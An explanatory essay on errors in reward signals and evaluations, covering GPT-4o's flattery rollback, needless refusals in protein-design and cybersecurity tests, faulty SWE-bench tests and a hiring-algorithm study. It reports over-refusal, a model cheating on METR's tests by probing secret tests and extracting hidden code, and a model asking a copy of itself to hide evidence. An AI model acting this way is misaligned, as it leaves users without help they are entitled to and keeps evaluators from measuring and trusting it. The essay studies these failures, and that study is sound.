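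OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

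The case fits Christiano's argument in that training on a faulty signal made a bad behaviour common. But the fault didn't last, because OpenAI could go back to the old version. Doing so couldn't undo anything users had already done on the new version's advice. The evidence about the cause is also limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up signal may have mattered less than it seems.

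### Cheating on a test of ability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a different optimistic error when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

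The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A grader that accepted every passing result would therefore have produced an estimate at least 24 times as high as the usual method did. The usual method can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts is no better, since it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its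 competitors.

These results don't show why the model cheated. Undeserved rewards during training could have taught it to, but METR thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Needless refusals

A chat model that refuses a harmless request makes a pessimistic error, because it treats a useful answer as worse than no answer. Training may have penalised harmless answers, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. Some needless refusals also result from a deliberately pessimistic rule. For example, a developer may prefer turning away many honest biologists to helping one person make a weapon.

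On broad tests, the rate at which models refuse harmless requests can be very low. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.1 model refused 0.08% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for its predecessor, Opus 4, a difference smaller than the margins of error. The share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 97.27% with Opus 4 to 98.76% with Opus 4.1, so on these tests the extra caution had little visible effect on harmless requests.

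The rates can be far higher in a sensitive field. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed in how dangerous the target was. For example, one task asked for a protein that binds tightly to a common human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates over all the prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. On a subset of 12 harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%.

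The two tests covered very different subjects, so the thousandfold difference between these figures and those from 2025 doesn't show that needless refusals became more common. A model can refuse very few requests on average and still be nearly useless to people in one profession. Weidener and colleagues think the refusals came from a filter around Anthropic's models rather than from the models' own reasoning, because 99.8% of the refusals cited safety policy and they seemed to follow a few standard templates.

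The quantity J from the experiments with answer checkers also measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. Here, J is the model's refusal rate on the most dangerous versions of the requests minus its rate on the harmless versions. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all the prompts, but it did no better than Grok on 15 separate requests written to deserve refusal, because both models refused every one. Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dangerous requests.

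J is an imperfect standard because even the most dangerous versions describe legitimate research. A model's J falls if it helps a scientist develop a treatment for a toxin. The researchers also had an interest in the result, since they work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had met refusals of this kind of request in their own work.

How much a refusal matters depends partly on whether it blocks the only way to a good outcome, which is the exception Christiano makes. A person can rephrase the question or try another model, but an automated system that uses one model for a series of steps may stop at the first refusal. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a needless refusal, such a system would fail to finish about 40% of the time. Weidener and colleagues cite a test of automated protein design in which three of six models refused every task.

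Developers have adjusted their models toward both more and fewer refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic began to allow Opus 5 users at every access level to search source code for vulnerabilities, and reported that the model's rate of needless refusals was among the lowest of its recent models. In September, Anthropic loosened the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to allow the same kind of search. Defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, so refusing fewer defenders in this way increases the risk of helping attackers.

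### Tests that rejected correct programs

Pessimistic errors can also distort the tests that developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model must fix a bug without seeing the tests used to grade its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems.

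In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct program that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem's tests covered three faults, but its description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other defects.

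OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the share of faulty problems among all 500 is probably lower, though still at least 16%. An audit of failures also can't find wrong programs that passed, and the automated attack described by Gupta and Joshi shows that some do pass on this set.

The pessimistic errors also helped to create optimistic ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the software's release notes. A skilled programmer using only the description would probably have failed. The faulty tests therefore favoured models that had been trained on the answers, and a verifier with the same fault could reward memorisation over programming skill.

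OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Both optimistic and pessimistic errors affected the new set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks were too strict or vague, and that a company that ranks models had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

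### Applicants nobody interviewed

An employer normally never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, whereas a rejected program can be run again. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied this problem at a large American company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. They had records of 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

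Li and colleagues built two screening algorithms that used the results of earlier interviews to predict the chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The exploit-only algorithm selected the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring algorithm used a version of the UCB rule, which adds a bonus for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the company's records. Both updated their predictions after every 100 applicants. The table compares the algorithms' selections with the recruiters' choices from 2018 onwards, for the same number of interviews.

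| Who selected the applicants | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Exploit-only algorithm | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters, who must have rejected many people the company would have hired. The exploit-only algorithm had a higher hire rate overall, but its selections seemed to get worse over time, and by the end the two algorithms were about equal. These estimates were too noisy to show a clear difference at any stage.

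The exploring algorithm did not start selecting fewer Black and Hispanic applicants as it gathered results. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these applicants did well enough in interviews to justify the algorithm's choices. If so, the exploit-only algorithm was probably passing over good candidates from these groups because it had seen too few applicants from them.

The real data covered too short a period to show how either algorithm learned, so Li and colleagues also ran a simulation. In it, the quality of Black applicants rose during 2018 until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm soon detected the change. The exploit-only algorithm selected few Black applicants, so its pessimistic error lasted much longer, though the algorithm eventually corrected it.

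Neither algorithm chose real interviewees, so Li and colleagues estimated how the algorithms' selections would have done from the results of similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. This would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters could spot weak applicants in ways the records don't capture. To check, they relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. If recruiters could do this, the applicants picked by the strictest ones should have done better in interviews, but those applicants did not.

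A harder problem is that the study measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions. If interviewers underrate some group of applicants, the reward signal for that group is too low, and exploring more by interviewing more of them would only confirm the error.

Li and colleagues point out that credit scoring and loan approval have the same structure. A lender can see which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

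### Which errors get noticed

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company, which would hire 100 of them if it interviewed everyone. It has time for only 50 interviews and makes five hires. Its records show the other 45 interviews as unsuccessful, and each was the result of an optimistic error. Each of those interviews could have gone to one of the 95 good applicants the company turned away, so it also made at least 45 pessimistic errors, none of which appear in its records. The recruiters were bad at telling good applicants from bad ones, but someone who counted only the recorded mistakes would conclude that they were far too generous.

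An agent that learns from reward widens this gap, because people have more chances to notice behaviours it repeats than behaviours it has dropped. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within about two days of completing the release. The faults in SWE-bench Verified remained after three experts reviewed each problem in 2024, and OpenAI published its audit 18 months after releasing the set. The two cases differ in many other ways, but they illustrate why a list of incidents will tend to understate pessimistic errors.

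The understatement is smaller when someone sees what the system rejected. Users notice needless refusals and can complain about them, which may partly explain why developers measure refusals so closely. But users who get a dull answer usually don't know the model could have written a better one.

Some optimistic errors are hard to notice too, especially if they please or deceive the people who would report them. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A falling count of incidents could therefore mean that optimistic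 errors have become either rarer or harder to detect.

Better evidence comes from checking cases that the system would normally reject. OpenAI did this by asking engineers to examine failed programming problems, and Weidener and colleagues by writing requests they knew were harmless. A company could do the same by interviewing 100 rejected applicants chosen at random. If it would hire ten of them, its recruiters are doing no better than chance.
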